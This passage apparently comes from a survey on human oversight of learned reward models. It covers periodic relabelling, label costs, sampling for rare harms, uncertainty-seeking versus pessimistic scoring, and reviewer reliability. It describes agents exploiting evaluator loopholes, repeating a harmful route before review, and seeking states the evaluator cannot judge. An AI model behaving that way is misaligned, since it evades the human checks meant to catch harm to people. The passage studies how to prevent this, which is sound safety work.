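As training changes the agent's behaviour, designers need judgements about different things. They can pause training at intervals, have people judge samples of the agent's latest behaviour, retrain the evaluator on the old and new labels together, and continue. Labelling new behaviour in this way allowed Ibarz and colleagues' annotators to mark down loopholes in Atari games. It also adds examples of behaviour missing from the original data, which reweighting old comparisons can't do.

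Kazantzidis and colleagues measured 7.9 seconds per comparison. At that rate, ten rounds of 10,000 comparisons would take about 220 hours. Their clips were short and the rules were simple, so judging moral cases with a history to read would probably take much longer.

Each correction also comes after a delay. If a robot runs 10,000 episodes between rounds and discovers the route over the blanket in the hundredth, it can repeat the route thousands of times before anyone reviews it. More frequent rounds would shorten this delay but require more labels in total or leave fewer for each round. Even a short delay can matter in an emergency, such as when a person in a river needs help before a reviewer can reply.

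Random samples can miss rare behaviour. If the robot drives over an occupied blanket in one episode out of 1,000, a sample of 500 episodes has a 39% chance of including such an episode. Designers could also have people check the cases with the highest uncertainty, using a measure like the one Xu and colleagues use to choose cases for their judge, or ask for a judgement when a detector raises an alarm. Neither method finds mistakes in situations that resemble the training data, so some random checks are still worth doing.

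One round of retraining may not be enough. Once the evaluator penalises the blanket route, the agent looks for another, which may also be missing from the labels.

### When to seek uncertain states

ReQueST looks for uncertain states, while pessimistic scoring steers agents away from them. Hahami and colleagues show how closely related the two are. If the possible rewards for a response follow a bell curve with mean m and variance σ², the two approaches replace the reward with

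m + σ²/(2β) or m − σ²/(2β)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With m = 0.5, σ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, the same response counts as 0.9 for an agent that seeks uncertainty and 0.1 for one that avoids it.

Seeking out unfamiliar states makes sense when reaching them does no harm and someone will label them before the agent learns from the evaluator's scores. A learned simulator can meet both conditions. Avoiding unfamiliar states makes more sense in the real world, especially when the harm would be irreversible or a label is unlikely. Asking for a judgement is also more useful when the agent would repeat the act many times. If there is a 1% chance that the evaluator's approval is wrong and the agent would act on it 10,000 times, a correct label prevents 100 wrongful acts on average.

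A designer can do both by using one policy to search for questions in the simulator and a separate, cautious policy in the nursery. If a single policy did both jobs, training could reinforce its tendency to seek out states that the evaluator can't judge. The search should also focus on uncertainty that more data could remove, which excludes cases like the crying baby, where the uncertainty comes from people disagreeing.

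### Whether the person asked can judge

All these methods assume that somebody knows the answer. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent against its mentor, so an agent that matches a careless mentor counts as successful. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

It also matters whether people are asked to demonstrate actions or judge them. Their mentor, like Cohen and Hutter's, shows the agent what to do next, while ReQueST's user judges what the agent might do. Cohen and Hutter warn that people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. For example, a careful nurse would never sign a petition 10,000 times under invented names, but might approve each signature if shown the log one entry at a time.

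Kazantzidis and colleagues provide some evidence about how accurate the answers need to be. Their method still worked well when they corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips. For pairs with an unsafe clip, it tolerated corruption somewhat up to 10% but failed above 15%. Two people were asked to label the same 600 pairs. Among the pairs both answered, they disagreed on 2% of those involving danger and 23% of the rest. But at least one of them skipped 210 of the 600, often because the simulated images were faulty or the case was debatable. The 2% figure therefore leaves out many of the hardest cases. A danger such as driving on grass is also much easier to recognise than a moral wrong.

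Some unfamiliar cases are difficult only because a fact is missing. Almost anyone can judge the route over the blanket after learning that there is a baby under it, so designers need to show reviewers what the robot may have affected. In a truly unprecedented case, reviewers may have all the facts and still have no settled view. Suppose a care robot could imitate the voice of a dementia patient's dead husband, and the patient became calm whenever it did. Reviewers might give a quick answer that they would reject after a week's thought or after talking to the family.

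Training on that quick answer would also make the case look familiar. In Xu and colleagues' formula, a new training example lowers the uncertainty about similar cases whether or not its label is right. In Plaut and colleagues' design, unfamiliarity no longer prompts the agent to ask once the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar situation. One hasty judgement could therefore remove the signal that led to the question. Reviewers need a way to answer "I don't know", and designers need to keep treating such cases as unfamiliar until people have had time to think them through.
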